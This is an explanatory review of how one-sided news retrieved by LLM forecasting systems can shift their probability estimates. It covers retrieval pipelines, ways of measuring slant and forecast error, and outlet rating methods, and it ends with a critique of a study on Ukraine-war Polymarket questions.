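# How slant in retrieved news affects AI forecasts and judgments

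## What slant is and how it can reach a forecast

Forecasting systems built on large language models estimate the probability of future events. Most of them search the news first, because the events that matter happen after the model's training data ends. Researchers call this search retrieval, and they call all the text the model receives, including the articles, its context. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reported that one such system matched human superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) on ForecastBench, a standard set of forecasting questions. But a system that reasons from the news can also absorb its slant. Slant is a consistent tilt toward one side in what a source reports, omits or emphasizes, and a source can be slanted without saying anything false.

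Polymarket, an online prediction market, has listed many questions about whether an attacking army will capture a named town in Ukraine by a given date. Its users trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays one dollar trades at 8 cents, the price implies a probability of about 8%. For *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026) collected 65 such markets on territory, of which 3 resolved "yes". The base rate, or share of markets that resolved "yes", was a little under 5%.

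*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as estimating P(Z = 1 | I), where Z is 1 if the town falls and I is all the information available before the forecast date. In practice, a forecaster sees only a few articles drawn from I, and most of the problems arise from this.

### From the question to a probability

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline that later work still follows. A language model breaks the question into sub-questions and turns each into a search query. For the town, the queries might cover how far away the front line is, whether reinforcements have arrived and which roads remain open. The system sends the queries to news search services and fetches articles published before a cutoff date. A language model rates each article's relevance from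 its title and first 250 words. The system drops the articles with low ratings, and the model summarizes the rest. A forecasting model receives the question, its resolution rules and the summaries, writes out its reasoning and gives a probability. The system samples several forecasts and combines them with a trimmed mean, an average that gives less weight to extreme values.

A forecast can rest on a small part of the news searched. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) searched 17.4 million articles with five generated queries plus the question itself and took the 20 closest matches. Their standard forecaster kept at most ten articles rated 4 or higher on a six-point relevance scale, reduced each to at most eight bullet points, and took the median of five forecasts. A probability for the town would rest on at most 80 bullet points.

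The cutoff date matters because researchers usually test these systems on resolved questions, whose outcomes they already know. An article from the day after the town fell would reveal the answer. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) examined this risk by running 10 to 20 date-filtered Google queries for each of 393 resolved questions and collecting about 100 pages per question. Lu and Zhang distrusted the dates printed on articles, which ranged from 1995 to 2029 in their archive, so they used the time a crawler collected each page. A model's training data can also contain the outcome, and no search filter prevents that.

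Newer systems let the model choose what to search for. Alur and colleagues built one in which several agents work independently, each choosing its next query based on what it has found so far. A supervisor agent then looks for disagreements among them and searches again, and a statistical correction adjusts the final forecast. The search tool in *AlphaBet* (2026), another forecasting agent, returns five hits by default, each with a snippet of about 280 characters, and the agent decides which articles to open. Adaptive search can repair a poor first query, but it can also compound an early slant if the first few articles shape what the agent looks for next.

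### Where slant can enter

The first way slant can enter a forecast is through the archive that the system searches. Khandoga and colleagues linked their full set of 111 Ukraine questions, some of them about diplomacy, to 16,457 English-language articles. Western media supplied 89% of these articles, and Ukrainian outlets writing in English supplied 2.1%. The archive held no Ukrainian-language military analysis, so no ranking method could have retrieved any.

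Retrieval then narrows the choice further. In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) asked three models with web search for the latest news on 24 topics, every day for a week, and compared the results with Google News. GPT-4o-mini returned about 11 different outlets per topic, compared with about 20 for Google News. By an independent site's outlet ratings, it also favored more right-leaning and more factual sources than Google News did, while Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned modestly to the left. The choice of model alone changed which outlets came back, though these models are now old and were asked for news rather than a forecast.

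Rating articles for relevance also filters some out. An article that doesn't describe the state of the town's defenses until its twelfth paragraph may be rejected if the rating is based only on its first 250 words.

A summary can introduce slant by leaving out facts. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a catalogue of bias types, describes a German newspaper's account of a poll about the public broadcaster ARD. The newspaper correctly reported that 22% of respondents thought ARD's programs leaned left, but omitted the 19% who thought them conservative. A model that summarizes an article containing both figures and keeps only the first produces the same slant, and the forecasting model that reads the summary has no sign that anything is missing.

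The forecast then depends on how much weight the model gives to what is left. Lu and Zhang ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 500 resolved questions with and without retrieval. Its average forecast was 0.33 without articles and 0.49 with them, although only 15% of the questions resolved "yes". Nobody had slanted those articles on purpose. This model seems to have treated news about a possible event as evidence that the event would happen. Larger models may do this less.

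Finally, the model has a tilt from training before it sees any article. Khandoga and colleagues gave three models a market overview and the current price, but no news, and asked for the price a week later. On the territorial questions, the forecasts were too high by 1.0 percentage point for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.2 for GPT-5-mini. The full English-language context, which included news, a price chart, a war map and traders' comments, added 2.4, 0.5 and 1.4 points, in the same order. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore had the smallest initial tilt but the largest increase from context. This split between training and context is rough because the no-news figures also reflect how each model handles the price, and Khandoga and colleagues call it exploratory.

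### Falsehood, random error and lopsided evidence

Economists define slant by comparing outlets. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014), in *Media Bias in the Marketplace*, treat an outlet as a rule that turns facts into reports. Outlet A is to the right of outlet B if a reader who thought she was reading B, but was actually reading A, would tend to shift her beliefs to the right. Their example is a set of statements about a 2003 battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra, all of which could be true together. Fox News reported that US forces had killed "at least 54" Iraqis, while the New York Times wrote "as many as 54". Only Fox mentioned eight captured Iraqis, and only Al Jazeera mentioned the civilian bodies in the city's hospital.

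Gentzkow and colleagues call this kind of selection and coarse summary "filtering", and separate it from "distortion", where an outlet misreports or hides what it knows. Other researchers use "informational bias" for slant that comes from the choice of true facts rather than from loaded wording. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) distinguishes several forms of slant, including leaving out facts that a reader needs, giving opposing sides unequal space, and presenting the same facts as success or failure.

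Fact-checking does not catch filtering. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Factual Yet One-Sided* that an answer can restate its sources faithfully and score well on automated faithfulness tests even when all the sources argue for one side.

Random error differs from a tilt because it goes in both directions and shrinks as the system averages more runs. When Lu and Zhang ran the same forecaster twice on the same questions, changing only the random seed, the two forecasts differed by 0.06 on average. Noise of that size can easily hide a tilt of three or four points in the forecast for a single town. Alur and colleagues found averaging runs essential to good performance, but it doesn't remove a tilt that every run shares.

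Some consistent errors also have causes other than slant. Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge toward 50%, so they may give an event with a true probability of 85% a forecast of 60%. On questions where "yes" is rare, hedging raises the forecast. In the town example, that would look exactly like a slant toward the attacker.

Slant is hardest to distinguish from coverage that is lopsided because the evidence is lopsided. If the defenders are running out of ammunition, honest reporting will lean toward capture, and so should the forecast. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* describes weight-of-evidence reporting, communication researchers' term for coverage that weights each position by the evidence behind it. The opposite failure is false balance. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a medical review, finds it in coverage that presented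 the US president's September 2025 warnings about the drug and scientists' rebuttals as two equal sides.

False balance can mislead even well-informed readers. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) showed participants a complete count of how film critics had judged a film or how economists had judged a policy claim. Some participants also saw one comment from each side and were told how the comments had been chosen. Despite having the full count, these participants distinguished less clearly in their ratings between cases where the experts strongly agreed and cases where they were divided. The effects in the film studies were small to moderate, and the subjects were people, so the study gives only a reason to suspect a similar effect in language models.

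A balanced set of sources therefore does not guarantee an accurate forecast. Gentzkow and colleagues argue that a "centrist" rule for selecting facts has no special standing, because the best selection for a reader depends on the decision that reader faces. In the town example, five articles that expect capture and five that expect the defense to hold suggest even odds, although about one such town in twenty falls. Sources that are balanced in one respect can also all lack the same information. For example, an equal mix of left-wing and right-wing American outlets would still contain no Ukrainian-language military analysis.

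### Measuring a tilt

Pass-through is how much a forecast changes when the slant of the retrieved text changes but the question and the model stay the same. If the forecast for the town is 6% with one set of articles and 9% with a set more favorable to the attacker, pass-through is 3 points. Hedging and training tilt affect both forecasts, so much of their influence cancels out. The with-and-without comparison in Khandoga and colleagues is similar, but it changes the amount and type of material as well as its slant.

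Directional bias is the average signed gap between forecasts and a reference. Forecasts of 4%, 9% and 12%, against market prices of 3%, 5% and 8%, have a directional bias of +3 points. The bias depends on the reference used. Khandoga and colleagues found that Polymarket overestimated capture by 3.5 points compared with actual outcomes, so a forecaster that copied the market would have no bias measured against prices but a bias of +3.5 points measured against outcomes.

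The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (coded 1 or 0), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. An 8% forecast that the town will fall scores 0.0064 if it holds and 0.8464 if it falls. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Halawi and colleagues' system scored 0.179, and the human crowd scored 0.149.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If forecasts are calibrated, about 20 of 100 events given a 20% chance should happen. Expected calibration error measures how far forecasts depart from this agreement. An analyst sorts forecasts into bins, takes the absolute gap between average forecast and observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. If 80 forecasts say 10% and 4 of those events happen, while 20 forecasts say 30% and 8 happen, the gaps are 0.05 and 0.10, and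 the calibration error is 0.06. Directional bias is only +2 points because the two gaps have opposite signs and partly cancel. In Lu and Zhang's runs with retrieval, the gaps almost never cancelled. Qwen's average forecast was 34 points above the base rate and its calibration error was 0.343, so nearly all of its miscalibration was overestimation.

These measures can disagree sharply about the same forecaster. Suppose towns fall 5% of the time. If p is the true frequency, a constant forecast f has an expected Brier score of

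p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The first term is uncertainty that no constant forecast can remove, and the second is the penalty for the tilt. Always saying 5% gives 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Always saying 8.5% adds 0.035², or about 0.0012, for a total of about 0.0487. The table also includes a third forecaster, who says 1.5% or 8.5% at random.

| Forecaster | Directional bias | Expected calibration error | Expected Brier score |
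|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 |
| Always 8.5% | +3.5 points | 0.035 | 0.0487 |
| 1.5% or 8.5% at random | 0 | 0.035 | 0.0487 |

Directional bias is the only measure that distinguishes the steady tilt from the noise. The third forecaster's calibration error also depends on the bins, and it disappears if the 1.5% and 8.5% forecasts share one. The Brier penalty is so small that a modest sample can rank the forecasters wrongly. With 3 captures among 65 towns, the 5% forecaster scores slightly better than the 8.5% forecaster, but with 5 captures the order reverses. Bias was a similarly small share of the error in real data, where squared bias made up only 2% to 9% of the models' squared error in Khandoga and colleagues' study.

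Errors in a forecast matter more when someone has to act on it. Suppose a relief agency has a warehouse in each of the 65 towns, and moving the stock from one costs 7 units while losing it costs 100. The agency should move the stock whenever the probability of capture exceeds 7%. At 5%, it leaves all the stock in place, with an expected loss of 325 units. At 8.5%, it moves all the stock, at a cost of 455 units.

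## How slant in news is measured

Researchers need to quantify slant before they can measure how far it shifts a forecast. The usual shortcut is to rate an outlet and apply that rating to all its articles, as Minici and colleagues did when they compared chatbots' sources with those of Google News. Other methods measure slant from an outlet's vocabulary, from individual articles and sentences, or from the facts an article includes.

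### Ratings of whole outlets

AllSides, an American company, rates only political lean. Its scale runs from −6 (far left) to +6 (far right), and "Center" covers −0.99 to +0.99. In an editorial review, panelists from the left, center and right read an outlet's reports, hear each other's views and each give a rating. AllSides averages the ratings within each political group and then averages the three results, so that a large group cannot outvote a small one. If four panelists on the left each give +1, one in the center gives 0 and one on the right gives −2, the plain average is +0.33, but the AllSides rating is −0.33.

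AllSides also runs blind surveys, in which ordinary readers across the political spectrum rate a sample of headlines and reports. It usually averages the two methods and gives old reviews less weight, down to 10% after two years. It warns that a survey gives only a small snapshot of an outlet's content. AllSides (2026) says all its methods aim to find out how people across the spectrum perceive news, so the score is best read as a measure of perceived lean.

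Ad Fontes Media's *Methodology* describes how the company rates outlets by scoring individual articles. Three analysts, one left-leaning, one center and one right-leaning, score the same article for reliability and bias, then compare and discuss their scores. The outlet's score is a weighted average in which low-quality and highly biased articles count for more, so an outlet with nine mild articles and one extreme one can get a more extreme score than its typical article. The company keeps the exact weights secret. It has scored over 94,600 articles and programs and fully rated about 4,770 sources, an average of roughly 20 items per source. Since the most popular outlets have several hundred, many others must have fewer than 20.

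Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology* sets out two separate scores, based on at least 10 headlines and 5 full stories. The bias score runs from −10 (left) to +10 (right) and combines economic ideology (35%), social values (35%), balance in straight news reporting (15%) and bias in editorials (15%). An outlet with centrist views and neutral editorials but completely one-sided news reports would score 10 × 0.15 = 1.5 to the left or right, which is within the "Least Biased" band of −1.9 to +1.9. Few real outlets fit that description, but a forecasting system mostly retrieves news reports, and their balance accounts for only 15% of the score.

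The factuality score has the same gap. It runs from 0 (best) to 10 and combines failed fact checks (40%), sourcing (25%), transparency about ownership and authorship (25%) and one-sidedness or omission (10%). An outlet that had perfect scores on the first three and was as one-sided as the scale allows would get an overall score of 1.0, which still counts as "High" factual reporting.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, scores their reliability from 0 to 100. According to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, its nine criteria include whether a site publishes false content, corrects its errors and separates news from opinion. The study treats sites scoring below 60 as unreliable. A site can do well on these three criteria and still leave out important parts of a story.

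| System | What it scores | Where the score comes from |
|---|---|---|
| AllSides | Political lean | Mixed panels and blind surveys |
| Ad Fontes Media | Political lean and reliability | Three analysts per article, then a weighted average |
| Media Bias/Fact Check | Political lean and factuality | Editors' review of a sample of stories and the outlet's fact-check record |
| NewsGuard | Reliability | Nine journalistic criteria |

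Ratings of outlets' reliability tend to agree, even though the raters use such different criteria. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of ratings and found correlations between 0.32 and 0.86. They also combined the sets into one score for each of 11,520 news sites. Most sites lacked ratings from most of the sources (one set, by professional fact-checkers, covered only 60), so they first used a statistical model to fill in the missing values. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of ratings that captures the most variation between sites. That combination, called PC1 (for "first principal component"), captured 68% of the variation. The published version leaves out NewsGuard's ratings, which the company does not allow others to release. On a scale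 from 0 to 1, Reuters scores 1.00, the New York Times 0.86, Fox News 0.53 and Breitbart 0.30.

The agreement is real but somewhat inflated. One of the six sets is an index of unreliable sites that draws on Media Bias/Fact Check's own low ratings, so those two were almost certain to agree. Lin and colleagues also produced several versions of the data with missing values filled in, and kept the one in which the ratings correlated most strongly. Reuters still ranks above Breitbart, but both problems matter for a study that relies on small differences in the middle of the scale.

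PC1 also does not distinguish left from right. The left-wing site Daily Kos scores 0.41, and the right-wing Daily Caller scores 0.47. A researcher who used PC1 to pick articles for a forecasting test could swap one site for the other and see almost no change in the score, even though the slant had reversed.

Any outlet score describes an average, but a forecasting system reads individual articles. Lin and colleagues note that the New York Times can be fairly left-leaning while remaining accurate, and that low-rated sites often reprint Associated Press articles. Those reprints then receive the site's low score.

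A "Center" rating doesn't mean an outlet is neutral. AllSides tells readers that "There is no such thing as unbiased news", and it places Reuters at −0.8, close to the border with "Lean Left". The center is also that of American politics, and Media Bias/Fact Check acknowledges that its scale remains tailored mainly to the United States. When a forecaster asks whether a Ukrainian town will fall, an outlet's views on taxes and abortion are poor evidence of whether it overstates the attacker's progress, and left-wing and right-wing outlets may all rely on the same briefing.

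### Comparing outlets with politicians

Economists have tried to measure slant without raters by comparing outlets with members of Congress, whose politics can be inferred from their votes or districts. In *A Measure of Media Bias*, Groseclose and Milyo (2005) counted how often 20 American outlets cited 200 think tanks and policy groups, and how often members of Congress cited the same groups in speeches. Each member already had a score from 0 to 100, based on how Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal lobby group, graded their votes. For each outlet, Groseclose and Milyo estimated the score of a member who would cite the groups in the same proportions.

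In their model, the probability that a speaker with score x cites group j is

P(j | x) = exp(a_j + b_j x) / Σ_k exp(a_k + b_k x).

Here a_j reflects how often everyone cites the group, and b_j reflects how much more attractive the group becomes as the speaker's score rises. Members' scores are known, so their speeches can be used to estimate a and b. An outlet's score is unknown, so its estimate is the value of x that best fits its citations. Groseclose and Milyo estimated a, b and the outlets' scores together.

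Suppose there are two groups, one liberal and one conservative. Members who score 30 cite the liberal group half as often as the conservative one, and members who score 70 cite it twice as often. The logarithm of the ratio of liberal to conservative citations rises in a straight line with the score, x, from −0.69 at 30 to +0.69 at 70. An outlet that cites both groups equally therefore scores 50, and one that cites the liberal group four times as often scores 90.

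Groseclose and Milyo placed 18 of the 20 outlets, all but the Washington Times and Fox News's *Special Report*, to the left of the average member of Congress. This result assumes that reporters choose whom to cite for the same reasons politicians do. Politicians cite think tanks to win arguments, but a reporter may cite one because its expert knows the subject and is easy to reach. Citations in Congress can also give a misleading picture of a group's politics. The American Civil Liberties Union came out near the middle, in part because Republicans quoted its objections to a campaign finance bill.

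Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, replaced citations with phrases. They searched the 2005 record of debates in Congress for the 1,000 two- and three-word phrases that the parties used most unequally. For example, Republicans preferred "death tax" where Democrats preferred "estate tax". They measured each member's position, y, by George W. Bush's share of the 2004 presidential vote in the member's district or state. For each phrase p they fitted a line, a_p + b_p y, that predicts how often a member uses it. If f_pn is how often newspaper n uses phrase p, the newspaper's estimated position is

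ŷ_n = Σ_p b_p (f_pn − a_p) / Σ_p b_p².

With a single phrase, the method finds the Bush vote share that corresponds to how often a newspaper uses the phrase. If the frequency of "death tax" rises in a straight line from 2 where Bush won 40% of the vote to 6 where he won 60%, a newspaper with a frequency of 5 gets a position of 55%. With many phrases, those that separate the parties most sharply count for more. Across more than 400 daily newspapers, the measure was much more closely related to the politics of a paper's readers than to the identity of its owner.

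Phrase counts can confuse topic with slant. For example, a newspaper near the Mexican border may write about border security because it is local news. Counting phrases or citations also doesn't detect facts that an outlet leaves out, and both methods need a legislature whose members' positions and speech can be used for comparison. *Automatic large-scale political bias detection of news outlets* (2025) describes a similar problem with MediaRank, a ranking that uses outlets' tone toward well-known Democrats and Republicans, because media in much of the world rarely discuss these people at length. In war coverage, a report may well cite an American military think tank, but how often senators cite the same think tank doesn't show whether the report exaggerates the danger to a town.

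### Labels on articles and sentences

*In Plain Sight* (Fan, White et al., 2019) introduced BASIL, a dataset that covers 100 news events with one article per event from each of Fox News, the New York Times and HuffPost. Annotators marked every passage that seemed likely to sway a reader's view of a person or group, and labeled each as either lexical bias, meaning loaded wording, or informational bias. "The senator stormed out" is lexical bias if the senator simply left. "The senator, who missed three votes last year, left the meeting" is informational bias, because the missed votes have nothing to do with the meeting and make the senator look bad.

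Of the 1,727 passages marked, 1,249 contained informational slant and 478 lexical slant. A tool that searches for loaded words would therefore miss most of the slant in these articles, and asking a model to rewrite them in neutral language would leave most of it in place.

Deciding whether a true detail is relevant background or pushes readers toward a view takes judgment, and annotators working separately often marked different passages. Pairs of annotators then discussed their differences and settled on final labels. This makes the dataset cleaner, but the final labels don't show how uncertain a single reader's label is. Annotators can mark a detail that an article includes for no good reason, but they can't mark a missing fact because there is no sentence to label. Reading three reports on the same event side by side helps them notice omissions, as long as one report contains the fact.

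Framing analysis identifies which aspect of an event an article makes central. In *The Media Frames Corpus*, Card, Boydstun and colleagues (2015) labeled articles on immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage with 15 general frames, such as economics, morality and security. Their annotators also agreed only moderately with one another. An article about the Ukrainian town could treat its possible capture as a military problem, a humanitarian disaster or a bargaining chip in negotiations. The frame affects which facts seem relevant, but it does not always favor the same outcome, since a military frame can support a forecast of either capture or a successful defense.

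### Language models as raters

Human labels are expensive, so researchers have tried using language models instead. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) collected the homepages of 2,302 English-language outlets and asked six models whether each outlet was reliable. All six gave usable answers for 2,286 of them. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the outlets it considers unreliable. They did worse on reliable outlets, of which GPT-4o mini called 32% unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. These two models also called unreliable about three quarters of the outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check places in the middle for credibility. Among reliable outlets, the models called right-leaning ones unreliable more often than others. Loru and colleagues attribute this to associations in the training data between right-wing language and misinformation, rather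 than to a partisan preference.

High agreement doesn't show that a model can recognize slant in a text. When Loru and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash just an outlet's web address, its F1 score (a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms) fell only from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.79 to 0.77. The models seem to have relied largely on prior information about each outlet's reputation.

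For *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025), Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 where each outlet stood on topics such as immigration, gun rights and taxes. They then trained a smaller model to predict Media Bias/Fact Check's label from the answers. It was correct for 93.5% of outlets when the choices were left, center and right. A similar method predicted three levels of factuality with 80.6% accuracy. With five political categories, the best accuracy fell to 70%, and that model identified only 39% of the "left-center" outlets, so these labels are least reliable for mildly slanted outlets. In a separate test, Llama 3 70B labeled 87% of outlets correctly from their names alone, but only 75% from summaries of their articles.

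Language models have little information about the reputations of outlets that few people write about. Mujahid and colleagues found more errors on less popular outlets and on those outside the United States. Yang and Menczer (2024), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, found that larger models more often declined to rate an outlet because they lacked information. These refusals are useful because they show researchers which outlets a model lacks the information to rate.

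Prama and Islam (2025), in *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, tested nine models on the country's 20 most popular outlets. The models' credibility ratings had an average correlation of 0.72 with one another but only 0.45 with those of a human panel. Either the models share an error or the panel is wrong, or both. The panel's 32 members were mostly young people with a background in journalism or media studies, and their ratings are a weaker standard than professional ones. The study classified outlets politically by their links to the country's two main parties, with "independent" as a third option, rather than as left or right. The panel called 19 of the 20 outlets independent, so the political labels barely distinguished the outlets.

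Results from Germany look much better, but they may overstate how well models rate outlets. Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, compared three models' ratings of 27 American and 20 German outlets with those of Media Bias/Fact Check and found correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. Two of the models sometimes named rating organizations in their explanations, which suggests that they had seen such ratings in training and may have been repeating them. Wenzel Neves and colleagues also warn that a scale made for American two-party politics may misplace German outlets, in which case the high correlations would partly reflect mistakes that the models and raters share.

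In the survey data for American outlets, Democrats' trust in an outlet had a correlation of 0.72 with the expert credibility rating used as the answer key. The correlation for Republicans was −0.47, though with only 27 outlets that figure was not statistically significant. Democrats and Republicans came much closer to the experts, and so to each other, on which way an outlet leans. Ratings of lean are therefore a safer basis for a study of slant than ratings of credibility, at least if the study needs labels that people across American politics would accept.

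### One article at three levels

Suppose a news agency with the same ratings as Reuters publishes a report on the fighting near the Ukrainian town. Eight facts bear on whether the town will fall. Four favor the attacker, who has taken two villages, cut a road, moved artillery forward and gathered more troops than the defenders have. The other four favor the defenders: they still hold the river crossing, they have received a fresh brigade, the attacker has lost many vehicles, and floods have made the fields impassable. The report, written in plain language, includes all four facts that favor the attacker but only one that favors the defenders, their hold on the river crossing.

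At the outlet level, the article is rated "Center", with a reliability score of 1.00. At the article level, an annotator finds no loaded words or partisan position and would probably also call it neutral. At the fact level, the article covers 100% of the evidence for capture and 25% of the evidence against, a gap of 75 percentage points in the attacker's favor. Researchers can score a model's answer the same way, by checking which side's facts it keeps.

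Fact-level scoring comes closest to what a forecaster needs, but the score depends on which facts someone chooses to list. A simple count gives the flooded fields as much weight as the fresh brigade. A list drawn from other English-language articles would also miss any facts those articles left out, so an article that omitted the same facts could score as balanced.

These methods all measure the text, not its effect on a reader's beliefs. Measuring that effect requires a test of pass-through. Ten loaded adjectives might leave the forecast for the town at 5%, while leaving out the brigade might raise it to 15%. The effect also depends on what else the reader has seen. If a model has another article that mentions the brigade, the omission has little effect.

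## Forecasts about Ukraine made from English-language news

Khandoga and colleagues came close to testing whether slant in real war news passes through to forecasts. They showed language models different sets of material about the same Polymarket questions and compared the forecasts. They concluded that English-language coverage makes models forecast too many Russian captures, and that the distortion comes mainly from the sources rather than the models. There is fairly good evidence that the material raised the forecasts, but much weaker evidence that slant in the news caused the rise.

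### The questions and the material

The 111 questions ran between January 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 65 were territorial and 46 were diplomatic, about negotiations, sanctions and whether President Zelensky would wear a suit. For each question, the researchers picked about eight cutoff dates, typically 16 days apart, and showed the model only material from before the cutoff. The model then forecast the contract's price at seven later times, from six hours to seven days ahead. Using four models and five bundles of material, the researchers collected about 93,000 forecasts.

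The models had to predict the contract's price up to a week later, rather than whether a town would fall, and they always saw the current price. This gives the researchers far more to score against than 65 outcomes, but the starting price already reflects whatever news the traders have read.

Condition A gave the model a market overview and the current price. Condition B added a chart of past prices, and condition C added English news articles instead. Condition D combined the chart and the news with a map of the front and comments by Polymarket traders. The last condition added Ukrainian military sources to D: front-line maps, the General Staff's daily loss reports, defense news sites and 47,009 posts from 16 Telegram channels.

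Three of the models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini, none of which is still current. The researchers call these "clean" because their training data ended before the markets resolved. The fourth, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was a control whose training data they believed included the outcomes. If a model raises its forecast after reading the news even though its training data showed that the town held, missing information about the outcome can't be the reason.

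### A formal model of tilted sources

The study includes a small formal model of what should happen when a forecaster lacks one set of sources. Let z be the attacker's true chance of success, expressed as a score. English-language sources (E) and Ukrainian ones (U) each send a signal about z, with a constant tilt β and some random noise:

x_E = z + β_E + noise, x_U = z + β_U + noise.

The language model starts from a prior score μ, which is its view under condition A. It then takes a weighted average of the prior and the signals it receives, with weights λ:

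g(D) = (λ_0 μ + λ_E x_E) / (λ_0 + λ_E)

g(D + U) = (λ_0 μ + λ_E x_E + λ_U x_U) / (λ_0 + λ_E + λ_U).

A logistic function turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−g)), so a score of 0 means 50% and negative scores mean less.

If English sources tilt further toward the attacker than Ukrainian sources do (β_E > β_U), and the model gives Ukrainian sources any weight, then leaving out the Ukrainian sources raises the expected score. Noise averages to zero, so the expected English and Ukrainian signals are z + β_E and z + β_U. Including Ukrainian sources therefore adds a term to the average that is lower than the English signal, which lowers the average.

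Suppose the model averages the prior and the signals with equal weights, and that in log-odds the prior for the town is −2 (12%), the English signal is 0 (50%) and the Ukrainian signal is −3 (5%). The model's forecast from English sources alone is −1, or 27%. Adding the Ukrainian sources lowers it to −1.67, or 16%.

The proof has a gap, though. An extra term lowers an average only if it is below that average, and the average here includes the prior. Suppose the prior is −4 (2%), the English signal is again 0, and the Ukrainian signal is −1 (27%). English sources alone give −2, or 12%. Adding the less tilted Ukrainian sources raises the score to −1.67 and the forecast to 16%. The proposition also needs the Ukrainian signal to be lower than the score the model reaches without it. This probably held on average in the experiment, because forecasts did fall when the researchers added Ukrainian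 sources, but their stated assumptions do not guarantee that fall.

### How far the forecasts rose

On territorial questions, the clean models' seven-day forecasts were on average 2.0 points above the later market price in condition A and 3.4 points above it in condition D. The increase from A to D was 2.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro (p = 0.0001) and 1.4 points for GPT-5-mini (p = 0.002), and both remained significant after a correction for the eight main tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash's increase of half a point was not significant even without the correction (p = 0.066). The average gap between the conditions grew with the forecast horizon, from 0.1 points at six hours to 0.3 at one day, 0.8 at three days and 1.4 at seven days.

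This rise is the most solid result in the study. The researchers subtract the same later price from both forecasts, so the difference between the forecasts doesn't depend on whether that price was right. Captures were rare and the forecasts were already too high, so a further rise most likely made them less accurate.

The levels are harder to interpret than the rise. Khandoga and colleagues write that English context brings the models close to the market's overestimate of 3.5 points. But that overestimate is measured against outcomes, while the models' +3.4 is measured against market prices a week later. If those prices were still about 3.5 points too high, a forecast 3.4 points above them was nearly 7 points too high. Khandoga and colleagues do say that the true distortion is probably larger than their figures. Their formal appendix defines directional bias against outcomes, but the main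 text measures it against the later prices.

They attribute the +2.0-point bias in condition A to training data, but part of it may have a simpler cause. A model that just repeated the current price would show a positive bias whenever prices fell during the week, and the price of a contract that ends at zero has to fall at some point. The short-horizon figures fit this explanation, because the average bias in condition A was −0.3 points at six hours and became clearly positive only later.

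The market's own overestimate of 3.5 points is based on very few events. The significance test treats 382 forecast dates as separate observations, although they come from 65 markets, of which only 3 resolved "yes". If every market counts equally, the overestimate amounts to about 2.3 captures, so two more captures would have removed most of it. The researchers call the outcomes a genuine but low-power reference.

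Resolutions can also be wrong. Polymarket settles territorial bets using a map from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington. In November 2025 someone edited that map to show a false Russian advance in the city of Myrnohrad, as 404 Media reported in *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*. A related bet paid out before ISW removed the edit, according to NV's *Unauthorized edit to Ukraine frontline map triggers massive betting payout* (2025). One such false resolution would matter in a sample with only three captures.

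Even if the market did overprice capture, slanted news is only one possible reason, because political bettors seem to overpay for unlikely events in general. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) examined 588 million Polymarket trades. In the politics category, purchases below 10 cents lost an average of 16% when each market was weighted equally and 46% when each dollar was. Losses of that size on an 8-cent contract mean it was overpriced by 1.3 or 3.7 points. The pattern depends on how contracts are grouped. Across all categories, the loss on cheap contracts became a 4% gain when related contracts were counted as one event. Still, the pattern shows that a market can overprice capture by 3.5 points without any influence from slanted news.

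The rise from 2.0 to 3.4 points could also have arisen without slant. If traders have already read that the attacker took two villages, the 8-cent price reflects that news. A model that reads the same report and raises its forecast counts the news twice. Complete and fair reporting would also produce this error, as long as the attacker was the side making progress.

*LiveTradeBench* (2025), a test in which AI agents trade on live markets, includes a similar case. On October 13, 2025, most of the agents switched from "no" to "yes" on a ceasefire in Ukraine that year after seeing two news items that the benchmark's developers describe as optimistic. In one, Zelensky said the Gaza deal brought hope for Ukraine. The market price hardly moved. Coverage that favors the attacker would not explain this overreaction toward peace. However, this is a single episode, and agents did profit from a price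 rise a few days later.

### Whether 50% is the right comparison

Khandoga and colleagues found that when English context raised a forecast, the rise was wrong 64% to 72% of the time. The error rate was 63.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.9% for GPT-5-mini, 71.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 72.1% for the control model. All four rates were significantly above 50% (p < 10⁻⁶). They conclude that the error rate comes from the news corpus.

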